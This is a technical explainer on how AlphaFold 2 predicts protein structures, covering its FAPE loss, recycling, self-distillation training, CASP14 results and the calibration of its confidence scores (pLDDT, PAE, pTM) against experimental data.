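Two residues are enough to show the calculation, using their alpha carbons as the two atoms. Residue 1 is at the origin. In the true structure, residue 2 is at (6, 0, 3), in ångströms, and faces the same way as residue 1. In the prediction, residue 2 is shifted 2 Å to (6, 2, 3) and rotated 180° about the third axis.

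| Seen from frame | Atom | True position | Predicted position | Error (Å) | After clamping (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2 | (6, 0, 3) | (6, 2, 3) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | (−6, 0, −3) | (6, 2, −3) | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The average of the last column is 3.0 Å, so FAPE is 0.30. Most of this error comes from the half turn. If residue 2 had faced the right way, the error in the third row would have been 2.0 Å and FAPE would have been 0.10. A score based only on the distance between the two alpha carbons would show little error, because that distance is 7.0 Å in the prediction and 6.7 Å in the true structure. The direction a residue faces matters because it determines where the side chain goes, and a side chain that points the wrong way cannot make the right contacts.

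Clamping limits the effect of large errors. When a predicted structure has two accurate domains at the wrong angle to each other, many atoms in one domain are far out of place relative to the other. Without a limit, these errors could outweigh the smaller ones within each domain. The drawback is that a 30 Å error gets the same penalty as an 11 Å error, so reducing it slightly doesn't lower the penalty. The training code can switch the clamp off for some examples so that large errors count in full.

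FAPE also penalises mirror images. Reflecting the true structure from the example moves residue 2 from (6, 0, 3) to (6, 0, −3) but keeps all distances between atoms the same. The three backbone atoms of each residue lie in a plane parallel to the mirror, so the first two axes of each frame don't change. The third axis is computed from the first two by the same right-hand rule in both structures, so it doesn't change either. Seen from residue 1, the alpha carbon of residue 2 is therefore 3 Å below instead of 3 Å above, an error of 6 Å. The error seen from residue 2 is also 6 Å, and FAPE is again 0.30.

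In a whole protein, too, reflection reverses every atom's position along the third axis of every frame, so a mirror image can have a FAPE of zero only if all the atoms lie in one plane. This matters because the helices in natural proteins are nearly always right-handed, and a loss calculated from distances alone would not penalize left-handed ones. Jumper and colleagues describe FAPE as the main source of handedness in AlphaFold 2.

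Unlike the 2018 system, AlphaFold 2 can be trained end to end, so errors measured by FAPE in a finished structure change the weights of both the structure module and the Evoformer. According to AlQuraishi, the program also averages the loss over all eight rounds of the structure module, which trains the network to reach a good structure early.

### Recycling

After the structure module has produced a structure for ORF8, the program runs the whole network again. It supplies the original inputs as before and adds three results from the previous pass:

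- the first row of the MSA representation, as it stood after the last Evoformer block;
- the complete pair representation;
- the distances between the residues' beta carbons in the predicted structure, sorted into 15 ranges. Glycine has no beta carbon, so the program uses its alpha carbon.

The first item goes into the first row of the new MSA representation, and the other two go into the new pair representation. The frames do not carry over, so the structure module starts each pass with all the residues at one point again, but with better information about where to put them.

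In outline, the procedure is:

```
previous = zeros
repeat N times:
    previous, structure = network(sequence, alignment, templates, previous)
return structure
```

When AlphaFold 2 predicts a new structure, it normally makes N = 4 passes through the network, one initial pass and three recycling passes. It therefore applies 4 × 48 = 192 Evoformer blocks, although the network contains the weights for only 48.

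During training, the program draws the number of passes, N, from 1 to 4 with equal probability for each batch of proteins. It calculates the loss only for the structure from the last pass. Since the last pass can be anything from the first to the fourth, the same weights have to work with no previous structure and with a nearly finished one, and they have to leave a good structure unchanged. If N were always 4, no training example would reward the network for a good result on its first pass.

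During training, the program computes gradients only through the last pass and treats the results of earlier passes as fixed inputs. This mainly saves memory. To calculate how each weight affected the loss, a program normally has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every operation, and doing this for four passes would take about four times as much memory or computation as doing it for one. Instead, the earlier passes, of which there are 1.5 on average, only have to run forwards. Jumper and colleagues report that recycling adds little to the training time. OpenFold3, an open-source program from the AlQuraishi Laboratory (2026), also computes gradients only through the last pass.

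Stopping the gradients also means that training never adjusts an early pass to make its output more useful to a later one. Each pass is trained to produce the best structure it can and to make good use of whatever structure it receives.

Recycling can improve the prediction for a new protein, but it doesn't train the network, because there is no experimental structure to compare with and the weights stay fixed. The network can revise a structure that fits poorly with the alignment or with the patterns it learned in training, but it cannot detect errors in a structure that fits both. Some later programs stop recycling once the structure barely changes from one pass to the next, though a structure that has stopped changing may still be wrong.

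In the 2020 round, DeepMind also ran the trunk several times within each pass, using a different random selection from the alignment each time, and combined the results. This repetition was separate from recycling, which gives the network a structure to correct. Jumper and colleagues later found that leaving out the extra trunk runs made predictions eight times faster with little or no loss of accuracy. The time for a chain of 384 residues fell from 9.2 minutes to 1.1 minutes on one graphics processor.

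### 192 intermediate structures

Normally the structure module produces a structure only at the end of each pass. To see how the prediction develops before that, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained trunk and trained 48 additional structure modules, one to turn the tables into a structure at each Evoformer block. Over four passes, these modules produced a series of 192 structures for each protein.

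After the first few blocks, the series were surprisingly smooth, with small, steady improvements until the structure stopped getting better. How long this took varied greatly between proteins. For LmrP, a target with 408 residues, the network had both domains essentially right within the first few blocks but kept adjusting how they pack together for longer. For ORF8, which is only about a quarter as long, the network rearranged the helices and strands several times and needed nearly its full depth to reach the final structure.

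Two larger targets each showed both kinds of behaviour. In a 2,180-residue RNA polymerase from a virus that infects bacteria, some domains folded quickly and others took much longer. In an 863-residue target, the individual domains appeared early but their packing changed throughout. Some intermediate structures had parts of the chain stretched into long strings, which would be physically impossible in a real protein. The network can pass through such shapes because the structure module does not hold the chain together.

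The steps in these series are stages of a calculation, so they do not show how a protein folds in a cell. The added modules also introduce some uncertainty, because they show that a structure could be extracted from the tables after a certain block, but the trunk itself received only the ordinary recycled results at the end of each pass.

Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment mainly to find the rough structure in its early blocks, and much less to refine it afterwards. AlQuraishi offers a related explanation for the difference between LmrP and ORF8, which is that co-variation may determine the fold almost at once when a protein has many relatives, but the later blocks and the structure module may have to rely more on general knowledge of how proteins pack when it has few. Both explanations fit the intermediate structures, but a handful of proteins is too few to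 establish either.

### Removing parts of the network

Jumper and colleagues tested the design by training versions of AlphaFold 2 with parts missing, a method called ablation. They scored each version by GDT on 87 domains from the 2020 CASP round and by lDDT on 2,261 PDB chains that had little or no help from templates. They compared these scores with the average score of three complete networks trained from different random starting weights.

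Removing invariant point attention had little effect as long as the network still used recycling. This surprised AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper before publication, because many researchers had expected this part to be central. Without it, the network produces the frames directly from the single row of features for the target sequence, and the residues never exchange information based on their positions in space. The trunk must therefore already have put most of the information needed for the structure into that row.

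Sources differ on how much recycling improves accuracy. Jumper and colleagues write that it "contributes markedly to accuracy". Hayduk estimates that it adds roughly 4 GDT points on the CASP targets, a figure best treated as approximate. AlQuraishi judged from the same ablations that the network performed almost as well without recycling if it kept invariant point attention, but a reader of AlQuraishi's article objected that the lDDT score fell a lot. The disagreement may come partly from the use of two test sets and two scores.

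Removing both invariant point attention and recycling reduced accuracy considerably. Each can apparently make up for much of the loss of the other, probably because both let the network revise a structure it has already drafted. Invariant point attention does this within the eight rounds of the structure module, which takes much less computation than another pass through the 48 Evoformer blocks. In the paper's supplement, the version without either did especially badly on proteins with few sequences in their alignments, where the network has to work out more of the structure without evolutionary evidence.

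## 2020: how AlphaFold 2 was trained on experiments and on its own predictions

AlphaFold 2 learned from experimentally determined structures and, through self-distillation, from structures that an earlier copy of itself had predicted. Jumper and colleagues report that training on experimental structures alone gives high accuracy, and that adding the predictions raises it further.

### Choosing and cropping the examples

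The experimental structures had all been released by 30 April 2018, and many were near-copies of one another. The training program therefore grouped the chains at 40% sequence identity and picked each chain with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its group. A group with 500 versions of a much-studied enzyme would supply, on average, as many training examples as a group with a single chain.

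The program cut a random stretch of 256 residues, called a crop, from each chain. A chain of 1,000 residues has 745 possible crops. Cropping saves memory and computation, especially in the triangle updates, but it removes context. For example, a helix may pack against a strand 400 residues further along the chain, and no 256-residue crop can contain both.

In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi calls it astonishing that a network trained on such fragments can predict proteins of more than 2,000 residues, and suggests why it works. The alignment shows which residues vary together, however far apart they are, and the network receives the whole chain at prediction time. During training, similar crops from different proteins may have different structures, which probably teaches the network that a crop alone can leave the structure uncertain.

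Each batch contained 128 crops, one for each of 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, and the program changed the weights once per batch. The main round of training took about a week and used about 10 million crops, or about 78,000 changes to the weights. A second round, called fine-tuning, used crops of 384 residues, more sequences from each alignment and smaller changes to the weights. It processed about 1.5 million crops in four more days, according to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, an article on how structure predictors use synthetic data. This round was slower largely because a crop of 384 residues needs about 3.4 times as much computation in the triangle updates as a crop of 256.

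DeepMind trained five networks from different random starting points, some with templates and some without, so that their predictions would vary.

### Other losses

The main training loss was FAPE, the error in atom positions measured relative to each residue. Training also used several other losses, which drew more information from the same examples.

AlphaFold 2 kept the distogram loss from the 2018 system as one of its training losses. It calculates the distance probabilities from the final pair representation with a single learned weighted sum, so this loss trains the Evoformer directly, without depending on the structure module.

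Another loss needed no structures. The program hid or changed some letters in the alignment, and the network had to restore them. Hayduk's working copy of AlphaFold 2 does this to 15% of the letters. Suppose the program hides the letter at position 7 of Relative B in the invented alignment from the first section. Relative B has E at position 3, and every other sequence with E there has K at position 7, so the best answer is K. To do well at this task, a network has to detect co-variation. Language models learn in a similar way, by filling in missing words. AlphaFold 2 thus learned its own way of extracting information from the alignment, instead of being given precomputed co-variation parameters as the 2018 network was.

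In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi judges this loss critical for proteins whose alignments contain few sequences, on which accuracy falls substantially without it. The loss gives no benefit when the alignment contains only the target, because there are no other sequences to compare the target with.

Other losses scored the positions of side chains and the network's estimate of its own lDDT. The program added the penalty for impossible bonds only during fine-tuning. It multiplied each loss by a fixed factor and added up the results. Hayduk gives factors of about 0.5 for FAPE, 0.3 for the distance bins and 0.01 for the confidence estimate, so the confidence estimate had little influence on how the network learned to place atoms.

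### Training on predictions

Self-distillation took four steps:

1. DeepMind trained a network on the PDB alone. In this role the network is called the teacher.
2. The teacher predicted a structure for each of 355,993 sequences, using the full alignments.
3. A filter marked the residues whose predicted positions looked unreliable, and the training program left these out of the loss.
4. DeepMind trained a new network, the student, from random starting weights. It had the same design and settings as the teacher, but 75% of its examples came from the predictions and 25% from the PDB.

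The sequences came from Uniclust30, a database that groups related proteins. According to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, which summarises the supplement to the AlphaFold 2 paper, DeepMind started with about 6.3 million sequences and kept about one in 18. It removed redundant sequences, those with 200 or fewer residues or more than 1,024, and those whose alignments had fewer than 200 sequences. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, so the last rule restricted the teacher to proteins it was likely to predict well.

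Of the 10 million crops in the main round, 7.5 million came from the 355,993 predicted structures, so the student trained on each prediction an average of about 21 times, usually with a different crop and a different selection from the alignment. During fine-tuning, it trained on each about three more times.

The student also saw each experimental structure less often than the teacher had. All 10 million of the teacher's crops came from the PDB, but only 2.5 million of the student's did. If the PDB had about 100,000 unique proteins, as Jumper and colleagues counted in 2021, the average number of repeats fell from about 100 to about 25. These figures are rough, because the program sampled by group and the training set was older than the count. Seeing each structure fewer times gave the student less opportunity to memorise it, which may account for part of the gain.

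### Filtering out unreliable residues

The filter did not use pLDDT. It measured how far the teacher's predicted distances differed from what one would expect without knowing the protein. As *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* gives the rule, the confidence of residue i is

cᵢ = average over j of D(P_ref ‖ Pᵢⱼ),

where D(P_ref ‖ Pᵢⱼ) = Σᵣ P_ref(r) × ln( P_ref(r) / Pᵢⱼ(r) ).

Pᵢⱼ is the teacher's distribution for the distance between residues i and j, and the sum runs over the distance bins r. The average covers every residue j within 128 positions of i along the chain. P_ref is a reference distribution for two residues with the same separation along the chain. DeepMind computed it from 1,000 random Uniclust30 sequences. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The training program masked every residue with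 cᵢ below 0.5.

The four-bin example from the 2018 system shows how this works for one pair of residues:

| Distribution | 4–8 Å | 8–12 Å | 12–16 Å | 16–20 Å | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vague prediction | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Definite prediction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The teacher's vague prediction is almost the same as the reference, so it adds little information about this pair. If most of a residue's pairs looked like this, its confidence would be close to zero and the program would mask it, but the residue would stay in the training data if most of them looked like the definite prediction.

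Because the program masked residues individually, it could train on part of a prediction. If a protein had a well-predicted domain and a loose tail, the program could still train on the domain. The tail's amino acid sequence remained in the input, but the teacher model's prediction of the tail's position did not count towards the loss.

### How a student can beat its teacher

A student network that reproduced its teacher's predictions perfectly would have zero loss on them, even though it had copied all the teacher's mistakes. It may therefore seem odd that a network can gain anything from the predictions of another network with the same design.

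Jumper and colleagues took the idea from image recognition. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) had trained a "student" network to classify images more accurately than the "teacher" network that labelled some of its training data. The teacher learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and then labelled photographs from another collection of 300 million. The student trained on both sets with added noise, which meant distorting its photographs, for example by changing their brightness, and randomly switching off parts of its network. It therefore had to match labels that the teacher had produced from undistorted photographs with its whole network running.

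AlphaFold 2's student also had less information than its teacher. For a hypothetical protein with 600 residues and 8,000 known relatives, the teacher would predict the structure from the whole chain and the full alignment, while the student would receive a crop of 256 residues and a random 1,000 of the relatives. The program would then thin the student's alignment further. Hayduk's copy of the program deletes five blocks of sequences during training, each containing 30% of the alignment. The blocks can overlap, so some sequences normally survive. If the teacher's structure is right, the student learns to predict it from less information. When the student later receives a full alignment, it may then predict the structure better than the teacher would.

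The teacher had also trained on crops and thinned alignments, but only for proteins in the PDB. Through self-distillation, the student trained on them for several hundred thousand more proteins.

Filtering also helps, because the remaining predictions are more accurate on average than the teacher's full output. Suppose the teacher misplaces 20 of every 100 residues, and the filter masks 25, including 15 of the misplaced ones. Of the 75 residues left, five are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%.

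Xie and colleagues tested how much the noise mattered by removing it from the unlabelled photographs only. The teacher and student were the same size, as in AlphaFold 2. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test photographs that each network labelled correctly:

| Network | 1.3 million unlabelled photographs | 130 million unlabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
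| Student with noise | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Student without noise | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Student with noise, taught by a teacher with noise | 83.7 | 84.4 |

With the smaller set, the student without noise did no better than a network trained only on the labelled photographs. With the larger set, it gained 0.3 points, while the student with noise gained 1.1. Adding noise to the teacher made the student worse in both cases, so the gain depends on the difference in evidence between teacher and student. AlphaFold 2's set of predictions was closer in size to the smaller set, which suggests that cropping and thinning were important for AlphaFold 2 too. But a protein structure contains far more information than a photograph's label, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

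DeepMind's version was otherwise simpler. Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, with each student becoming the next teacher, and their best student was much larger than the first teacher. Jumper and colleagues describe one round, with a student of the same design as its teacher. Two of their choices match findings from the image experiments: training on labelled and unlabelled photographs together worked better than training on the unlabelled ones first, and starting the student from random weights was sometimes better than starting it from the teacher's weights.

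### The measured gain

Jumper and colleagues measured the effect of self-distillation using the same CASP domains and PDB chains as in their other ablations. They write that it "considerably improves the accuracy of the resulting network". They plot the gain on each set with 95% confidence intervals but don't give it as a number.

Hayduk estimates that self-distillation added roughly one or two GDT points on the CASP targets, but gives no source for this and no figure for lDDT on the PDB chains. *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* quotes the ablation study as finding self-distillation to be "one of the most impactful components". Both descriptions could be right, because removing a single part of AlphaFold 2 sometimes reduces its accuracy very little. If Hayduk's estimate is about right, self-distillation added much less than the two metagenomic databases, without which AlphaFold 2 lost 6.1 GDT points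 on the CASP targets.

### Confident mistakes

The formula for cᵢ does not include the true distance, which is unknown. If the two residues in the four-bin example are 18 Å apart, the definite prediction is badly wrong but still scores 0.69. The filter removes vague predictions, which helps only to the extent that vague predictions are more often wrong. A confident mistake stays in the training data, and the student trains on it about 21 times as if a laboratory had measured it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem confirmation bias.

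The harm depends on whether the teacher's mistakes have something in common. If the teacher misplaces a loop in one protein and a helix in an unrelated one, the student has no general rule to learn, and the errors' effects on the weights may largely cancel. If the teacher makes the same kind of mistake in thousands of proteins, the student can learn it as a rule. Chains that take their shape only around a partner are a plausible source of such mistakes, because AlphaFold 2 predicts them poorly and the teacher received each chain without its partners.

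Experimental structures were the main safeguard against the student learning the teacher's mistakes. They made up a quarter of the student's examples, and a false rule would raise the loss on every one that contradicted it. Cropping the protein and thinning its alignment also helped, because they made the teacher's exact structure hard to reproduce. If a mistake came from a quirk of the full alignment, the student often would not have received the sequences that caused it.

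The teacher also stayed fixed while the student trained. In some other methods, a network labels its own new examples during training. Xie and colleagues found that these methods worked less well on ImageNet, and explained that such a network is still inaccurate when it starts labelling. AlphaFold 2's teacher had already finished training. It had also learned only from experiments, so its predictions did not contain errors inherited from an earlier teacher.

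With photographs, errors did not build up over more rounds of training. The accuracy of successive students rose from 87.6% to 88.1% and then 88.4%, although the last step also used twice as many unlabelled photographs for each labelled one. Every round included the original labelled photographs, so the result does not show what would happen to a network trained only on its own predictions.

These safeguards are weakest for proteins unlike any in the PDB. If the student learned a false rule about a common fold, many experimental structures would contradict it, but there may be none to contradict a false rule about a family that no laboratory has studied. The selection also left out proteins with fewer than 200 sequences in their alignments. Among the predicted structures, examples of alignments with few sequences could therefore come only from larger families with most of their sequences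 removed, and these may differ from small families in other ways.

The ablation would probably not reveal this kind of damage. An average can rise while predictions for a few families get worse, and both test sets contain only proteins whose structures laboratories have solved.

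## From 2020: the blind test and the confidence scores that made predictions usable

### The result in CASP14

In the 2020 CASP round, known as CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom. Jumper and colleagues calculated the median over 87 domains, using RMSD over the best-fitting 95% of residues. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Atoms compared | AlphaFold 2 (Å) | Next best method (Å) |
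|---|---|---|
| Alpha carbons only | 0.96 (0.85–1.16) | 2.8 (2.7–4.0) |
| All atoms | 1.5 (1.2–1.6) | 3.5 (3.1–4.2) |

The intervals come from recalculating each median on 10,000 random resamplings of the domains. The two methods' intervals are far apart, so AlphaFold 2's lead did not depend on a few targets where it happened to do well.

AlphaFold 2's median GDT-TS was 92.4 over all targets and 87 on those with no detectable relative of known structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The first AlphaFold's medians in 2018 were 68.5 and 58.9. After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi had thought template-free prediction might reach an average of about 85 in five years, and AlphaFold 2 reached a median above that in two. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues,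 2021), reports only four targets on which another group scored higher. The rest of the field had also improved, and the automatic servers of 2020 did about as well as the best groups of 2018.

CASP has few targets, and the organisers choose difficult ones. Jumper and colleagues therefore also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 PDB chains released after its training cut-off, excluding chains more than 40% identical to a template from before the cut-off. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å (1.40–1.56 Å). Ordinary PDB entries are easier on average, but the error was higher than in CASP, probably because this test scored whole chains, including the angles between their domains. The test covered far more proteins than CASP but was not blind, since the structures were already public.

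### "Largely solved", and the objections

CASP's press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) quotes the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych calling the problem "largely solved for single proteins". John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was a little more guarded in Nature's *‘It will change everything’*, saying "In some sense the problem is solved." Both judgments rested mainly on the two-thirds of targets for which AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 GDT. Above that score, the remaining differences between the predicted and experimental structures are about as large as experimental error and small movements of the protein would produce.

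AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of complexes, including one from a bacterial flagellum, where 52 copies of the protein interlock and part of each copy fills a gap in its neighbour. CASP had not told the predictors about the neighbours, so they could only model the chain alone. The structures of the other two targets came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that one of these proteins moves between several shapes, and that the best predictions of the other fitted the NMR measurements better than the experimenters' own structure did.

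The organisers also examined smaller disagreements. In seven targets, the best models differed from experiment only in short stretches totalling 105 residues. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably changed their shape. The most difficult targets tended to have the least precise experimental data, so the organisers could not tell whether AlphaFold 2 was really less accurate on them.

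CASP added a category for refining rough models in 2008 because its organisers believed that only simulating atomic forces could bring a model to atomic accuracy. The 2020 results overturned that belief, as no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly.

Some scientists objected to the word "solved". *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* separates the task of predicting a structure from the older question of how a chain folds into it. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a chain of 100 residues would need about 10⁵² years to try its possible arrangements at random, yet most single-domain proteins fold within seconds. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure without explaining how the chain reaches it, which makes it more like a powerful new laboratory instrument than a theory of folding. The article also gives reason to doubt that the network predicts a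 protein's natural state, since most of its training structures came from crystals. Because the network works from a whole family of sequences, it might miss the effect of a mutation in one of them.

Moult told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026) that proteins that switch between shapes, and the ways other molecules bind to them, present problems that "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

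### How the network learns to predict its own errors

AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a pLDDT, an estimate of its lDDT, because a biologist cannot tell from a median over 87 domains whether a particular loop in a protein is right.

The network learns to make this estimate from its errors on proteins whose structures are known. During training, each example goes through four steps:

1. The network predicts a structure.
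2. The program compares it with the experimental structure and calculates the true lDDT of every residue, using alpha carbons.
3. A small additional network, the confidence head, takes each residue's features from the end of the structure module and assigns a probability to each of a series of lDDT ranges, or bins.
4. The loss, as for distances in the 2018 system, is the negative logarithm of the probability in the correct bin.

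*SimpleFold* (2025), which describes a later structure predictor, uses 50 bins, each two points wide. SimpleFold's developers train the confidence head after the rest of the network and keep the other weights fixed, whereas in AlphaFold 2 the head trains together with everything else. AlphaFold 3 has to generate a complete structure just to train its confidence head, because its ordinary training does not produce one.

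To get a single score, the program multiplies the middle value mₖ of each bin by its probability pₖ and adds up the results:

pLDDT = Σₖ pₖ × mₖ.

Here are two invented residues, with five wide bins in place of 50:

| lDDT bin | Middle value | Residue A | Residue B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 20–40 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 40–60 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 60–80 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
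| 80–100 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **pLDDT** | | **70** | **70** |

For residue B the sum is 1 + 3 + 2.5 + 14 + 49.5 = 70. Both residues have the same published score, a pLDDT of 70, although A is almost certainly mediocre, while B is probably excellent but has a one-in-five chance of being badly wrong. If both had a true lDDT of 85, the loss would be 2.3 for A and 0.6 for B.

The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. Suppose 100 training residues have the same features, and 55 of them score between 80 and 100. The head minimizes the average loss by giving that bin a probability of 0.55. A probability of 0.95 would lower the loss slightly for those 55 residues but raise it a lot for the other 45.

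For a new protein, the head relies on features that accompanied large errors in training. Conflicting evidence in the alignment may be one of them, but nobody specifies which features the head should use. A low pLDDT does not cause the program to correct the residue, but the program does use the scores to choose between structures. It runs all five trained networks on a protein and ranks their predictions by confidence.

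### Errors between distant parts of a protein

Because lDDT covers only short distances, a predicted structure can have a high pLDDT throughout even though its domains are in the wrong places relative to each other. To detect such errors, DeepMind trained the networks a little further after CASP14 to also predict an error for each pair of residues.

The error for residues i and j is the eᵢⱼ from FAPE without its 10 Å limit. It measures how far j's alpha carbon is from its true position when the predicted and true structures are aligned on residue i. The network uses the pair representation to calculate a probability for each range of errors. According to *CONFIDE* (2025), a paper on detecting false structures, it uses 64 bins of 0.5 Å, covering errors up to 31.5 Å. The predicted aligned error (PAE) is the average error under these probabilities.

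The order of the two residues matters. In the two-residue FAPE example, the error was 2.0 Å when measured from residue 1 but 12.2 Å when measured from residue 2.

Biologists usually view PAE as a square plot with a row and a column for each residue. A protein with two well-predicted domains has two blocks of low error along the diagonal. If the error between the blocks is also low, the network predicts with high confidence how the domains fit together. If it is high, the arrangement of the domains in the predicted structure is arbitrary. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives the example of EGFR, a human receptor protein. AlphaFold 2 predicts its domains with high confidence, but the stretches between them have very low confidence and the arrangement of the domains is uncertain. PAE and pLDDT can also agree closely. EMBL-EBI's *PAE a measure of global confidence in AlphaFold predictions*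 notes that disordered segments tend to score badly on both.

The predicted TM-score (pTM) reduces the whole table of errors to one number for the chain:

pTM = maxᵢ (1/L) Σⱼ E[ 1 / (1 + (eᵢⱼ/d₀)²) ].

L is the number of residues, and d₀ is the same distance scale as in the TM-score. E is the average over the predicted error probabilities. The program calculates the sum for each residue i on which it could align the structures and keeps the highest result.

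A chain of 300 residues, for which d₀ is 6.4 Å, might have one domain of 200 residues and one of 100. If, for simplicity, the network predicts an error of 1 Å within each domain and 20 Å between them, each 1 Å error contributes 0.98 and each 20 Å error contributes 0.09. Aligning on the larger domain gives (200 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.09) / 300 = 0.68, and aligning on the smaller one gives 0.39. The pTM is the higher value, 0.68. The pLDDT of the same chain could be above 90 almost everywhere.

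On 10,795 chains newer than the training data, the correlation between pTM and the true TM-score was 0.85. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) found a similar correlation, 0.84, on 151 chains with more than 800 residues and no good template. AlphaFold 2 reached a TM-score above 0.7 on 70% of these long chains. In some cases where pTM was much too high, the predicted structure looked like a plausible second shape of the protein, so the prediction may not have been wrong.

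### What a confidence of 90 is worth

A confidence score is well calibrated if residues or chains with a score of 90 really do average about 90. Jumper and colleagues checked this on the same 10,795 chains, comparing each chain's pLDDT with its true lDDT. The best-fitting straight line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 therefore has an expected lDDT of 88.6, and one with a pLDDT of 70 an expected 68.6. The estimates are too high by less than 1.5 points across this range, which is very good for scores that a network calculates without access to the experimental structure.

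The line describes averages, however, and individual chains vary around it. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounts for 58% of the variation in true accuracy between chains (0.76² = 0.58) and leaves 42% unexplained. If the true scores of all the chains had a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores of chains with the same pLDDT would still have a standard deviation of about 10 × √0.42 = 6.5 points. A chain with a pLDDT of 90 could easily have a true score of 82 or 95. Some of this scatter must come from errors in the experimental structures. Across 2.8 million individual residues, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.73.

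DeepMind suggested two cut-offs. Above 70, the backbone is generally right. Above 90, the side chains are often right too, and about 80% of them are within 40° of the correct angle where they join the backbone.

### Confident predictions against experimental density maps

X-ray crystallography produces a three-dimensional map of electron density, into which the crystallographer fits a model of the protein. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with 102 such maps and with the models in the PDB. They calculated the maps without using the PDB models, so that the maps could not be biased towards the crystallographer's interpretation. They did use AlphaFold predictions to help produce the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

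The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect match, while the PDB models averaged 0.86. So where a prediction and a PDB model disagreed, the PDB model usually fit the map better.

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each alpha carbon lay from its position in the PDB model. For comparison, they did the same for 926 pairs of PDB structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different ways:

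| Confidence of the residue | Median error (Å) | Share with an error over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 | 5% |

About one in ten of the residues predicted with the highest confidence was more than 2 Å out of place. In PDB entry 7S5L, for example, six neighbouring residues with a pLDDT above 90 ran clearly outside the density. Most errors are small, but a few are much larger than a bell curve would predict, so the typical error is a poor guide to the worst one.

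Terwilliger and colleagues superposed whole chains, so their figure of 10% includes residues in slightly rotated domains. pLDDT does not cover that kind of error, so the figure does not mean that pLDDT is badly calibrated. When they smoothly distorted each prediction to remove these large-scale shifts, the median difference between prediction and PDB model fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, the same as for pairs of crystals after the same treatment. The last row of the table also shows that half as many residues move by over 2 Å merely because the crystal is different.

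The side chains give a better test of local accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues attached each predicted side chain to the backbone of the PDB model, which removed the effect of backbone shifts, and considered only residues with a pLDDT above 70. Of these side chains, 20% differed from the PDB model by at least 1.5 Å, and 7% clearly contradicted the density map. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Residues named in the original publications, often because they matter to the protein's function, were wrong just as often (53 of 733, or 7%). If the errors are independent, a chemist designing drugs to fit pockets lined with ten confident side chains can expect about half of those pockets to have at least one side chain that contradicts the data.

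Even so, these predictions were accurate enough to be very useful in the laboratory. The 102 maps came from a set of 215 recent structures that crystallographers had solved by a more laborious experimental method, probably because no similar known structure was good enough to start from. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that the usual, easier method worked for 208 of the 215 when it started from an AlphaFold model.

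### The human proteome and the AlphaFold database

In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all of the human proteome, the full set of proteins that human genes encode. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues had run AlphaFold 2 on one sequence per gene, with a limit of 2,700 residues, and obtained structures for 20,296 of 20,614 sequences. This took about 930 days of processor time, spread over many graphics processors. At the time, experimental structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins.

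*The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* divides the predicted residues by confidence:

| pLDDT | Share of predicted human residues | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 39% | Backbone and most side chains right |
| 70–90 | 24% | Backbone generally right |
| 50–70 | 10% | Treat with caution |
| Below 50 | 27% | Not a usable structure |

These shares exclude proteins without a prediction, mostly very long ones, which contain 7.5% of all human residues. If they are included, 58% of residues have a pLDDT above 70. Only 44% of proteins reach that level over at least three-quarters of their length. The proteins in the density-map comparison were far easier to predict, with 86% of their residues above 90, so the comparison's error rates for lower confidence levels are based on few residues.

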